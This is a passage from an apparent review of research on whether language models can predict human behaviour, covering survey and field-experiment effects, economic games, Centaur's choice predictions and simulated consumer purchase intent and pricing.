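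The direction of an experiment's effect is easier to predict than its size. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments, some on individuals and some on groups. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones, but how closely they matched varied with the task and with how the groups took advice. They conclude that such simulations are useful for finding treatments worth testing on real groups, even when the simulations get the size of an effect wrong.

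### What a pooled correlation can hide

A correlation over hundreds of effects from dozens of studies partly measures how well a model predicts which studies have large effects. That is less useful to the pollster, who wants to rank forty leaflets in one study. Suppose one experiment has three treatments with effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, and another has three with effects of 21, 22 and 23. If a model predicts 3, 2 and 1 for the first and 23, 22 and 21 for the second, it ranks the treatments backwards in both experiments, but its predictions still correlate with the real effects at 0.99.

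GPT-4 surely did better than that, but the example shows why megastudies are a harder test. A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many interventions on the same outcome, so knowing which outcomes are easy to change doesn't help predict which interventions will work better. Ashokkumar and colleagues also assembled 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The model's predictions correlated less strongly with the results than in the main archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Bickley adds that averaging the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that their errors partly differ.

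Bickley also reports somewhat higher accuracy for white and Republican samples, but Pew found that simulated opinions were especially inaccurate for Republicans. Both findings could be true, because a model can misjudge how many Republicans support a policy and still predict how much a message will change their support.

A more serious limitation for predicting behavior is that all outcomes in the main archive are self-reported. Participants read or watched something and then answered questions. When researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to discourage COVID vaccination, for example, the outcome was what people said they intended to do. The 0.56 factor therefore corrects predictions toward what people say. Webb and Sheeran's experiments showed that interventions change behavior less than they change intentions, so a forecast of actual vaccinations would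 need a further reduction. Survey answers alone can't show how large that reduction should be, or whether it would be the same for every intervention.

### The direction of 1,261 field results

Field experiments, which take place in people's ordinary surroundings, usually measure what people do. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, took 276 field experiments from leading economics journals. These covered subjects such as job discrimination, incentives in schools and household finance. They asked a language model to forecast the results directly, rather than to simulate the participants.

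Chen and colleagues first had Claude 3 Opus extract each experiment's design and conclusions from the published paper. Claude then wrote two false versions of every conclusion. If the paper had found that housing vouchers reduce employment, one false version was that vouchers increase it and the other was that there is no relationship. An OpenAI model received the design and the three statements in random order, and had to choose the true one. They repeated each question 20 times and calculated the share of correct choices. GPT-4o averaged 78% when they first asked it to list the factors that would decide the answer, and 75% without that step. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 68% with the step and 61% without it.

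Random guessing would score 33%, but economics journals mostly publish papers that report an effect, so always ruling out the "no relationship" option would bring a guesser close to 50%. Assuming that programs usually do what their designers hope would probably add more. So 78% is a real achievement, but it is less impressive than it seems when compared with 33%.

The score also doesn't measure how well a model predicts the size of an effect. Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from 86 conclusions, so that "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". A city deciding whether to pay for job training would want to know how much it increases income.

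Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's training data included the results by looking at papers published in 2024, since that data ended in October 2023. GPT-4o was more accurate on these papers than on those from any other year. This is reassuring, but less so than it would be in another field. Economists often circulate working papers years before journals publish them, so some of the 2024 findings were probably online well before October 2023.

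The model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so asking again rarely helps. The topic of an experiment is a poor guide to whether the model's forecast is wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas are harder to predict, but in their regressions, topic and tone together explain at most 8% of the variation in accuracy. For GPT-4o with the extra reasoning step, they explain so little that it could be chance.

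### Climate beliefs and planted trees

If a model does worse at predicting behavior in a field archive than answers in a survey archive, the cause might be that the archives cover different people, treatments or countries. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, avoided this problem by using an experiment that measured attitudes and an action in the same people. The experiment randomly assigned 59,508 participants in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to a control group. The interventions included reading about the scientific consensus and writing a letter as one's future self.

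The experiment measured belief in climate change and support for climate policies on scales from 0 to 100. It also let participants do tedious on-screen work to have real trees planted, up to eight. Doing this work is more than stating a judgment, because it takes effort and has a consequence outside the survey. But it is still a single task in an online study, and fairly different from how people heat their homes or travel to work.

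Li and Ji had three models simulate each participant from a profile covering age, gender, country, education, household appliances, political views and the person's estimate of how many climate scientists agree. For people in an intervention group, the prompt also included the intervention's text. The models predicted the three outcomes in separate runs. Li and Ji converted the number of trees to a scale of 0 to 100, so one tree is worth 12.5 points.

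The models' predictions of a person's score were off by an average of about 15 to 18 points for belief and policy support, and by 41 to 43 points for action, which is more than three trees out of eight. Ordinary regressions that used the same background facts did about as badly, so much of this error is probably because those facts don't help much in predicting who will do tedious work for a tree.

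The errors in treatment effects were also largest for action. Averaged over the three outcomes, the models missed the observed effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. As a test of forecasting, this comparison is unfair to the models, because Li and Ji fitted a separate regression for each experimental condition, using human data from that condition. For example, the regression that predicted what people would do after writing a letter as their future selves was fitted to data from people who had written one. Nobody forecasting the effects of a new intervention has such data. Still, the comparison shows that two methods can predict people's answers equally well while one makes errors twice as large in predicting the effects.

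Some of the error also comes from sampling noise in the human data. Li and Ji calculated effects separately for each country, and with 59,508 people spread over 62 countries and 12 conditions, each group had only about 80 people on average. If tree planting has a standard deviation of 40 points, the difference between two groups of 80 has a standard error of 6.3 points (40 × √(2/80)). Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would then differ from the observed effect by about 5 points on average.

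### When more realistic answers give worse effects

A researcher with no experimental results to check against would naturally choose the prompt that best reproduces real people's answers. Li and Ji tested this approach by trying several prompting methods on data from the control group and keeping two. The first gave the model the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental condition. The second asked the model to infer the person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation, and then predict the outcome from them.

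| | Average miss on a person's answers | Average miss on treatment effects | Correlation between belief and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 24.3–26.1 points | 8.7–9.4 points | 0.39 |
| Profile and six real examples | 22.8–25.0 points | Larger in 8 of 9 comparisons | 0.49 |
| Profile and reasoning from values | Mixed changes | 5.4–5.8 points | 0.75 |
| Real participants | | | 0.11 |

The ranges cover the three models, and the simulated correlations are for GPT-4o-mini. The prompt with six examples made every model's answers more realistic, so the researcher would have chosen it, but it increased the error in the effects for 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For action, Gemini's error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points and Claude's from 8.4 to 44.2. This happened even though the prompts for simulated people in the intervention groups included answers from real people who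 had received the same intervention. Reasoning from values, which the researcher might have rejected, reduced the error for 8 of the 9 combinations.

Realistic answers also don't show where a simulation can be trusted. Across countries, the error in predicting people's answers and the error in predicting treatment effects had a rank correlation of only 0.10. Only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the ten countries with the most realistic GPT answers and the ten with the most accurate effects. Li and Ji found a similarly inconsistent relationship in two further climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in total.

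Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found the opposite failure when they gave several models the instructions from nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models usually reproduced the effects that the experiments were designed to test, but the spread of their decisions often differed from that of real participants. Comparing effects therefore suits someone who wants to know whether a treatment works, but a supply-chain simulation should be checked against the distribution of real decisions, because a few extreme orders can matter a lot.

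### Do the models infer action from attitude?

Among the real participants, the correlation between tree planting and belief in climate change was 0.11, so belief accounted for about 1% of the variation in planting. In the simulated data, the correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.75, or 15 to 56% of the variation. Li and Ji suggest that the models partly extrapolate behavior from attitudes, so simulated people who worry about the climate tend to plant trees even though many real people with the same worry quit the task.

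Random noise alone can't plausibly explain the difference, although it weakens correlations in human data and Li and Ji ran the models with almost no randomness. If the belief scale were 90% reliable and the true correlation were 0.39, an observed correlation of 0.11 would require more than 90% of the variation in tree planting to be random.

The short profiles are a better explanation. When a method predicts two outcomes from the same few facts, neither prediction can reflect anything those facts leave out, such as Maria's patience with dull tasks or whether her children are home. The predictions are therefore more closely linked than the outcomes themselves. A regression would tighten the link for the same reason. The 0.75 is even less surprising, because that prompt told the model to derive the person's behavior from her values and beliefs. Some of the tightening therefore comes from the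 method of prediction and would appear even if the models had no mistaken theory of how people act.

The tight link between belief and action does not seem to be the main cause of the errors in treatment effects either, since reasoning from values produced both the tightest link and the most accurate effects. Li and Ji also tried instructing GPT-4o-mini to loosen the link. Telling it to infer attitudes and behavior independently raised its error on action by 2 to 3 points for all three interventions they tested. Telling it that behavior usually changes less and more slowly than attitudes lowered the error by 2 points for the message about scientific consensus, hardly changed it for one about social norms, and raised it by 8 points for the letter from the future self.

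Li and Ji also tested rewritten versions of the three interventions, including one that reversed the argument so that it opposed climate action. GPT-4o-mini's predictions of attitudes generally followed the text. Reversing the consensus message, for example, reduced its overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points. Its predictions of action changed too, but in no consistent direction. If the model had inferred action from attitude, an argument that lowered its prediction of belief should also have lowered its prediction of tree planting. Instead, its predictions seem to link action too closely to attitude across people, without accounting for how a particular intervention would affect action.

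Li and Ji used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which were small, cheap models even when new and are far behind the best models of late 2026. All of the experiments were about climate change, where the gap between concern and effort may be unusually wide, and the rewriting test covered three interventions and one model. Stronger models may well do better. Each newer model scored higher in Chen and colleagues' test, but the models only had to predict the direction of an effect.

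### Ranking interventions by what people do

Defenders of simulation could accept all of this and still argue that models are useful for ranking interventions. A health agency doesn't need to know the exact effect of each one if it can find out which to try first. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking this argument. It simulates two field experiments on COVID vaccination, in Sweden and rural Ghana, where official records confirmed who had been vaccinated.

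The Swedish trial offered some people 200 kronor to get vaccinated and gave others a nudge without money. The table shows how many percentage points each treatment added to the vaccination rate, both in the real data that Batistoni and colleagues held back for testing and in the predictions of five models without further training. It leaves out a fifth treatment, which removed reminders.

| | Payment | Social impact | Arguments | Information |
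|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.5 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 0.4 | 43.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.4 | 33.8 | 23.6 | 37.8 |

The payment was the only treatment with a statistically detectable effect, and none of the five models ranked it first. An agency that followed any of them would have chosen a nudge that added less than one percentage point. Three of the models predicted that the arguments treatment would raise vaccination by 24 to 43 points, but the actual increase was half a point. GPT-4o came close on the payment, but its prediction of 4.2 points equals the published Swedish result, so it may have reproduced it from its training data. The Swedish trial is in OLMo 2's training data, yet the OLMo models still predicted the result incorrectly, so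 exposure to a result does not guarantee recall.

In Ghana, a low cash incentive raised the vaccination rate by 13.3 percentage points and a high one by 11.2. GPT-4o predicted decreases of 5.5 and 3.9 points. Qwen3 32B predicted increases of 11.2 and 9.5, but Batistoni and colleagues can't rule out that it was trained on the published results.

They also compared the models with a forecast that no treatment would have any effect. In Sweden that forecast had a typical error of 2.3 points, compared with 2.9 for GPT-4o and 19 to 25 for three of the four other models. In Ghana its error was 10.2 points, compared with 14.0 for GPT-4o. The differences between GPT-4o and the no-effect forecast are too small to mean much, because chance variation among the real participants could alone produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. A single trial of ordinary size often can't distinguish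 a good forecast from a forecast of no effect, so a match with one experiment is little evidence that a company's simulation works.

Fine-tuning on a small pilot sample from the same trial brought most predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones, but the predicted effects were still no more accurate than the no-effect forecast. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned models on many past experiments, and reported response distributions closer to the human ones than GPT-4o's. The climate experiments show that closer distributions don't necessarily mean more accurate predictions of effects.

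The case for using models to rank interventions is therefore much stronger for messages that aim to change what people say. For these, GPT-4's predictions matched those of human forecasters across hundreds of effects, including some it could not have read about. For behavior, the best supporting evidence is Chen and colleagues' 78%, which mostly concerns whether a treatment raises or lowers an outcome. An agency choosing whether to fund a payment or a leaflet needs to know more than that both would raise vaccination. The Swedish result comes from only one trial, but it involves this kind of choice, and the models overrated treatments that consisted of words. An agency could reasonably use a model to discard the weaker drafts of a leaflet, but it should include the payment in the trial whatever the model predicts.

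## Predicting choices in games, gambles and laboratory tasks

A field trial like the Swedish one usually records a single act per person, such as getting vaccinated. In a laboratory, researchers can record hundreds of choices by the same person, pay real money for them, and ask survey questions on the same day. This makes it easier to compare how well a model predicts what people say with how well it predicts what they do, although the actions are small.

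### The same people, surveyed and paid

Park and colleagues made this comparison in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives, work, health and politics. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, and played five economic games in which they could earn up to $10.

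In the dictator game, a player decides how much money to give to a stranger. In the trust game, one player sends money, which is increased before the other player receives it and decides how much to return. These two roles count as separate games. In the public goods game, players decide how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate, although each would earn more by not cooperating. Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview.

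The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026, simulate each person.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Average error in the games | Correlation across people within a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 | |
| Same prediction for everyone | 59% | 0.28 | |
| Demographic facts | 60% | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Interview | 69% | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 73% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
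| The person's own answers two weeks later | 80% | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Errors in the games are fractions of the possible range, so 0.28 means that predictions miss by an average of 28% of the range. The interview raised accuracy on the survey by 9 points over demographic facts alone, but it did not reduce the error in the games. There, none of the simulations was meaningfully more accurate than predicting that everyone would make the average choice.

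Park and colleagues report that their interview-based simulations had a normalized accuracy of 83% on the survey with the older GPT-4o and 88% with Opus 5.5. On the games, it was 66% with GPT-4o and 48% with Opus 5.5. The lower game score is weak evidence that the newer model is much worse at predicting behavior, because each game figure is based on a correlation over only five choices per person, and the researchers divided by each person's consistency before averaging, which makes the result unstable. Before that division, the correlations hardly differ, at 0.51 and 0.48. A model can also raise its correlation by predicting that some games draw larger amounts than others from nearly everyone.

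The last column of the table avoids this problem by measuring how well the model predicts which players give more within a single game. The interview-based simulations correlated with the real players at only 0.11. People are less consistent in the games than on the survey, but correcting for this inconsistency raises the correlation only to 0.19. The same correction gives 0.66 for survey questions with ordered answers.

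A better explanation is that the interviews contained little about how people play. The researchers had Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and found that the answers to 41% of the survey questions were stated or implied, but that there was a basis for inferring a choice in the games in only 5.5% of cases. Two hours of talk about childhood and health insurance can reveal a lot about a person's opinions, but almost nothing about how she would treat an anonymous stranger when a few dollars are at stake.

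The study shows that a model can predict a person's survey answers fairly well and still be nearly useless for predicting the same person's paid choices. It doesn't show that real money makes people hard to predict. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same people how they would play for imaginary money and see whether the model predicted those answers better.

### One gamble, and the assumption that people are rational

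Suppose Maria can have $8 for certain or take a coin flip that pays either $20 or 50 cents. The coin flip's expected value, or average payout, is $10.25 (0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $0.50). Someone who cared only about expected value would take the coin flip, but many people take the $8.

Economists explain this choice by assuming that each extra dollar is worth a little less to a person than the one before. If Maria values money by its square root, $8 is worth 2.83 units to her. The coin flip is worth 2.59 units (half of √20 plus half of √0.5), the same as $6.71 for certain, so it is reasonable for her to take the $8.

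*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) found that language models predict more rational choices than people make. A model with this bias would be too confident that Maria takes the coin flip.

Park and colleagues found the same bias in the games when they tested Opus 5.5 in 2026. The simulated players made choices closer to the ones that earn the most money than real players did. Richer information halved most of the distortions in the simulations but did not reduce this one. The researchers also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers and choices. The fine-tuned model made the opposite error, predicting too much generosity. Its average error in the games fell to 0.24, but only because it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

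These results suggest that simulated people are too high-minded in some settings and too self-interested in others. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for healthcare, but simulated players in a paid game give too much weight to their own earnings. Correcting both kinds of prediction in the same direction would make one of them worse.

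Models don't always err toward expected value either. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and o1-mini, another OpenAI model, against surveys from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. The amounts in Maria's gamble come from the Sydney survey. The models received each respondent's city, age, gender, education and income, and chose between the same lotteries. Both avoided risk more than the respondents did. In Maria's gamble, they would take the certain $8 more often than people do, which would put their choices further from expected value.

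The difference may come from the prompt, which told the models to weigh expected income against potential risks. For respondents in Hong Kong and Nanjing, predictions were less accurate when the prompt was in Chinese than when it was in English. The human choices came from stated-preference surveys about transport, so they were not necessarily paid choices.

### Training a model on ten million choices

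If a model has the wrong assumptions about how people choose, a natural remedy is to train it on their choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments on memory, learning, gambling and many other subjects. In one common type of experiment, the "bandit" task, people choose repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts and have to decide when to stop exploring and stick with a good one.

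The researchers turned every experiment into text, with the instructions first and then each choice and its outcome in order. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur. They scored the model only on the words that recorded a person's choice, so training did not reward it for reproducing the instructions. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a set of added parameters equal to 0.15% of its size.

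Centaur gives every possible choice a probability. Its score is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made, averaged over choices. Lower is better. When Maria takes the $8, the model scores 0.22 if it gave that choice an 80% chance and 1.61 if it gave it a 20% chance. Giving both options 50% always scores 0.69. Unlike the share of correct guesses, this measure heavily penalizes a model that is confident and wrong.

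The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with specialist models, which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in experiments from the training data | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A bandit task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
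| Logic questions, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialist models in all but one experiment. This is a considerable achievement for a single model, since each specialist model applies to only a few kinds of task.

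The last row is less impressive. A score of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of about 19%. The questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers, and a random guess among five scores 1.61. Unless participants had more than five options, Centaur did not predict their answers well, although it beat Llama.

In most of these tests, Centaur also received the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Predicting someone's fiftieth pull of a slot machine from the first forty-nine is much easier than predicting the first pull. Binz and colleagues therefore ran some experiments in which Centaur received only its own earlier choices. In one bandit task, it earned about as much as people did and explored the uncertain option about as often. In another task, its simulated players varied in how they learned, much as real players do, whereas simulated survey respondents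 usually vary too little.

### What Centaur's critics object to

Some critics have reported that Centaur can predict choices even when they remove the task description. This suggests that it relies partly on shortcuts. For example, if someone has pressed the left button nine times out of ten, a model can predict another left press without knowing what the button does. That is a legitimate way to predict the next press, but it won't help a researcher who wants to know what the person would do if the left button paid half as much, because the answer depends on the task description.

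Binz and colleagues partly answered this objection in the original paper. When Centaur runs on its own earlier choices, it has no human habit to copy, so any human-like patterns must come from somewhere else. They also tested Centaur on a study whose participants predicted either other people's moves in economic games or those of an artificial player. Centaur was right about human responses 64% of the time and about artificial ones 35% of the time, so it had learned something specific to people. But these checks covered only a few kinds of experiment.

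In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios and changed a few letters or words in each so that the meaning changed completely. In one, a man cuts off a village elder's beard to shame him, which they changed to "shave him". The average human rating rose from −2.9, clearly immoral, to +0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly moved, from −3.9 to −3.8. They also report that Centaur's ratings differed notably from human ratings.

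This result is compatible with Centaur's success with new cover stories, because the two tests change opposite things. Binz and colleagues replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets and kept the structure of the task the same. Schröder and colleagues kept nearly all of the words the same and changed what they meant. A model that responds mainly to familiar patterns of text could pass the first test and fail the second. The second test goes beyond Centaur's training, because it uses moral ratings rather than choices. But Binz and colleagues say Centaur can simulate behavior in any experiment that can be put into words, so it's a fair test of that claim.

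*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to calling Centaur a model of cognition because Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think, and the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. According to Schröder and colleagues, Bowers and colleagues also object that Centaur is not bound by the limits of human cognition, so it can produce behavior no person would.

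A model that predicts choices without explaining them can still be useful in situations like those in its training data. The lack of a mechanism matters more in unfamiliar situations, because researchers then have no theory for working out which differences will change people's behavior. They can find out only by testing the model against people again.

### Using one task to predict another

Psych-101 doesn't link a person's choices in one experiment to the same person's choices in another. Centaur could therefore learn how people in general play a bandit task, but not whether people who explore a lot there also take more risks with money. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected linked data for *Cross-Centaur*. They had 601 people each complete up to six of twelve tasks, including bandits, gambles, estimation problems and social games, with bonuses for good performance. They then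 trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another.

To check whether the model used information about the individual, the researchers sometimes replaced the person's record with a stranger's. On gambles and similar trade-offs, the typical probability the model gave to the actual choice was 45% with the person's own record, 42% with a stranger's, and 41% with none. On tasks about categories and estimation, it was nearly the same with the person's own record (45.8%) as with a stranger's (45.6%). A person's choices in one task therefore contain some information about their choices in another, but either there is little of it or this model could extract only a little.

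Asano and colleagues also compared their model with a version of Centaur they had rebuilt from a smaller language model. When they left a task out of training entirely, the new model beat this version on 9 of the 12 tasks, but the average improvement was only about 0.006 on the measure Binz and colleagues used. The new model's simulated players also varied less than real players in how well they did on one of the bandit tasks.

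### When simulated players make better training data

All of these models predict human choices directly. Another approach is to have a language model play a game thousands of times, then train a much simpler program on the records. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, tried this with a hotel-booking game.

In each of ten rounds, a computer-controlled travel agent shows the player one of seven real reviews of a hotel. The player decides whether to go or stay home, and scores a point for going to a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. The agent scores whenever the player goes. Some agents always show the most flattering review, others are honest, and others adapt to what has happened so far, so the player has to judge the agent as well as the review.

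The researchers had records from 210 people who had played against six such agents on a phone app, in return for lottery entries or course credit. They had five language models play the same game, telling them, for example, to behave like an optimist or like someone who cares about the staff. They trained small prediction programs on either real or simulated players, and tested all the programs on 100 real players whose records they had set aside.

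A program trained on about 4,000 players simulated by Qwen-2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, predicted 79.1% of the real decisions, less than two percentage points better than the same program trained on 110 real people. This took nearly 40 times as many simulated players as real ones, but simulated players are cheap, so the comparison is sensible for a researcher with a small budget.

The researcher still needs data from real players to find out which language model to use. Only one of the five models produced better data than the 110 people did. Data from the worst, Llama-3-8B, gave an accuracy of about 72%, compared with about 77% for a crude method that ignored the history of the game and used only how positive the review was.

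Human data also improved the simulated players. Llama-3-8B had been the worst source of training data, but it became the best after Shapira and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same 110 people. The program trained on its simulated players then reached 80.1%.

The programs trained only on simulated players also produced less reliable probabilities, a weakness that accuracy doesn't measure. When a well-calibrated program assigns an 80% probability to a player going to the hotel, players in such cases go about 80% of the time. When the simulated players came from the fine-tuned Llama, the probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 15 percentage points. Adding the 110 real players to the training data cut this difference to 8 points without changing the accuracy. This matters to a company that uses the probabilities themselves, for example to estimate how many rooms to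 hold.

In the same study, language models whose players responded to past rounds as people do produced better training data. A more human response to the tone of the current review tended to go with slightly worse data. The comparison includes only a handful of models, but a further experiment supports the finding about past rounds. When the researchers let Llama remember only the last one or two rounds, its data became less useful. These results suggest that a good simulation has to capture, among other things, that a person who went to a bad hotel on an agent's recommendation may not trust the next glowing review.

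### From the laboratory to the shop

A paid laboratory choice shares some of the advantages of a purchase as evidence, because researchers record what Maria did and a careless choice costs her money. But it leaves out forgetting, changes of mind and old habits, since researchers wait for her answer and the task is usually new to her. She risks only a small bonus, not part of her rent. She also knows that researchers are recording her choices, which may make her more generous than she would be in private. A model could therefore predict laboratory choices perfectly and still overestimate how many people who plan to buy a water filter will do so.

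People's choices in the laboratory are also a weak guide to their other laboratory choices. In the study by Park and colleagues, the amounts people gave in the dictator game correlated at only 0.45 with the amounts they gave two weeks later, even though the game was set up the same way both times. Even a perfect prediction of what someone would give in one round of that game would be of little use to a charity that wants to know whether that person will donate in December, when the request is different, the sum is larger and there is a heating bill to pay.

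## Predicting purchases, prices and trading

Before manufacturing a new product, a company usually describes it to a few hundred people and asks how likely they are to buy it. Maria might see a picture of the $60 water filter and answer on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Companies would like to replace these panels with language models, or skip the survey and simulate the shop itself. Researchers have tested both ideas, but few have compared the predictions with sales.

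### Turning a written reaction into a rating

A language model that has to pick a number from 1 to 5 tends to pick 3. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in simulations of 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, which had 9,300 human responses in total. The researchers, who work for PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive, gave GPT-4o each respondent's demographic profile and the product description. It usually answered 3, while most of the real respondents had answered 4 or 5.

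Their alternative, called semantic similarity rating, lets the model answer in words. The simulated Maria might write, "I'd probably get it, but $60 is a lot for a filter." An embedding model then converts her reply into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers have written an anchor statement for each point on the scale, for example one for 5 that expresses a firm intention to buy. They compare the reply with each anchor using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction and lower when they diverge. Finally, they subtract the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and rescale the results to add up to 100%. With invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

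| Rating | Similarity to the anchor | After subtracting the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 28% |

The simulated Maria's average rating is 3.8. Without the subtraction, the five probabilities would all lie between 18 and 22%, and almost any reply would produce the same flat distribution, because all sentences about buying things resemble one another. Different wordings of the anchors give slightly different ratings, so Maier and colleagues repeat the calculation with six sets of anchors and average the results.

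The method made the simulated surveys look much more like the real ones. On a measure where 1 means identical distributions, GPT-4o scored 0.26 with direct ratings and 0.88 with the method.

### What 90% of human reliability means

A company mostly wants to know which of its ideas people like best. Maier and colleagues therefore correlated the simulated and human average ratings across the 57 products. To get a ceiling, they repeatedly split each survey's respondents into two random halves and correlated the two halves' average ratings. The simulation reached 90% of that ceiling. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the underlying correlation was 0.72. As with the test–retest ceiling, the score is relative, and a model could in principle exceed 100%.

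The result is still impressive, because the human averages were all close to 4.0 and the method had to detect small differences between them. The researchers also trained a conventional machine-learning program on half of the surveys and tested it on the other half. It scored only 65%, while semantic similarity rating scored 88% in the same comparison. But the researchers had adjusted the anchors by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new ones.

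When they left out the demographic profiles, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the human distributions even more closely, at 0.91, but its score for ranking the products fell from 92% to 50%. It gave nearly every product a high rating, as real respondents do, but mostly failed to identify which products they rated higher. A company that chose its method by how realistic the answers looked would have chosen this one, just as a researcher simulating the climate experiments would have chosen the wrong prompt.

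These scores all measure how well the simulation predicts purchase intent, not purchases. The products were hypothetical, so nobody bought them. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that simulated consumers can't fully capture factors such as budget constraints and exposure to marketing. Colgate-Palmolive could find out how much this matters by comparing the simulated rankings with the sales of products it later launched.

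### Prices inferred from choices

A company also has to set a price. In a conjoint study, people choose repeatedly among product profiles, and the researcher works out how much each feature contributes to their choices. Maria might choose between a $60 filter with a cartridge that lasts six months and a $45 filter with one that lasts three. Suppose the researcher estimates from many such choices that the longer-lasting cartridge adds 0.6 to a filter's appeal and each extra dollar subtracts 0.04. The longer-lasting cartridge is then worth an extra $15 to buyers (0.6/0.04).

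A language model can make these choices in place of people. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe used one to make conjoint-style estimates of willingness to pay, in a working paper cited by Maier and colleagues. But indirect methods such as conjoint studies, when used with people, overstate real payments even more than direct questions do, which is a drawback of copying them.

The narrow spread of simulated answers is a particular problem for pricing. Suppose four real customers would pay up to $20, $40, $60 and $80, and a simulation predicts $50 for all four. The average is right, but the simulation implies that a price of $50 would bring in $200. In fact, only two people would buy, and the company would take in $100. A price of $40 or $60 would bring in $120.

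In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce this kind of spread. They used a 2010 experiment in which Koreans imagined their weekly grocery shopping and said whether they would buy instant noodles, which of three brands, and how many packs. Each of 12 conditions promoted one brand with a coupon, a quantity discount, a free gift or a prize draw. Nobody had released the data, so the models are unlikely to have seen the results in training.

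The researchers compared ten models with a simple benchmark that makes the same prediction for every promotion, the overall distribution of human answers. The table shows the best model on each question.

| Question | Error measure | Best model | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would people buy noodles? | Average error in the share who buy | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Which brand? | Average error in a brand's share | 5.5 points | 18.0 points |
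| How many packs? | Distance between the real and simulated distributions | 1.47 packs | 0.64 packs |

The benchmark has the advantage of using human answers, which a company launching a new product wouldn't have. Still, the models did well only on brand choice, which was probably the easiest question. The prompt named the promoted brand, so a model could do fairly well by assuming that promotions attract buyers. Four of the ten models predicted that everyone would buy noodles whatever the promotion, which was nearly right, since about 95% of the real respondents said they would. The number of packs matters most to a shop deciding how much to order, but even the best model's distribution was more than twice as far from the human one as the benchmark's. Asking the models to reason before answering made the match worse, perhaps because people don't think much about which noodles to buy or how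 many.

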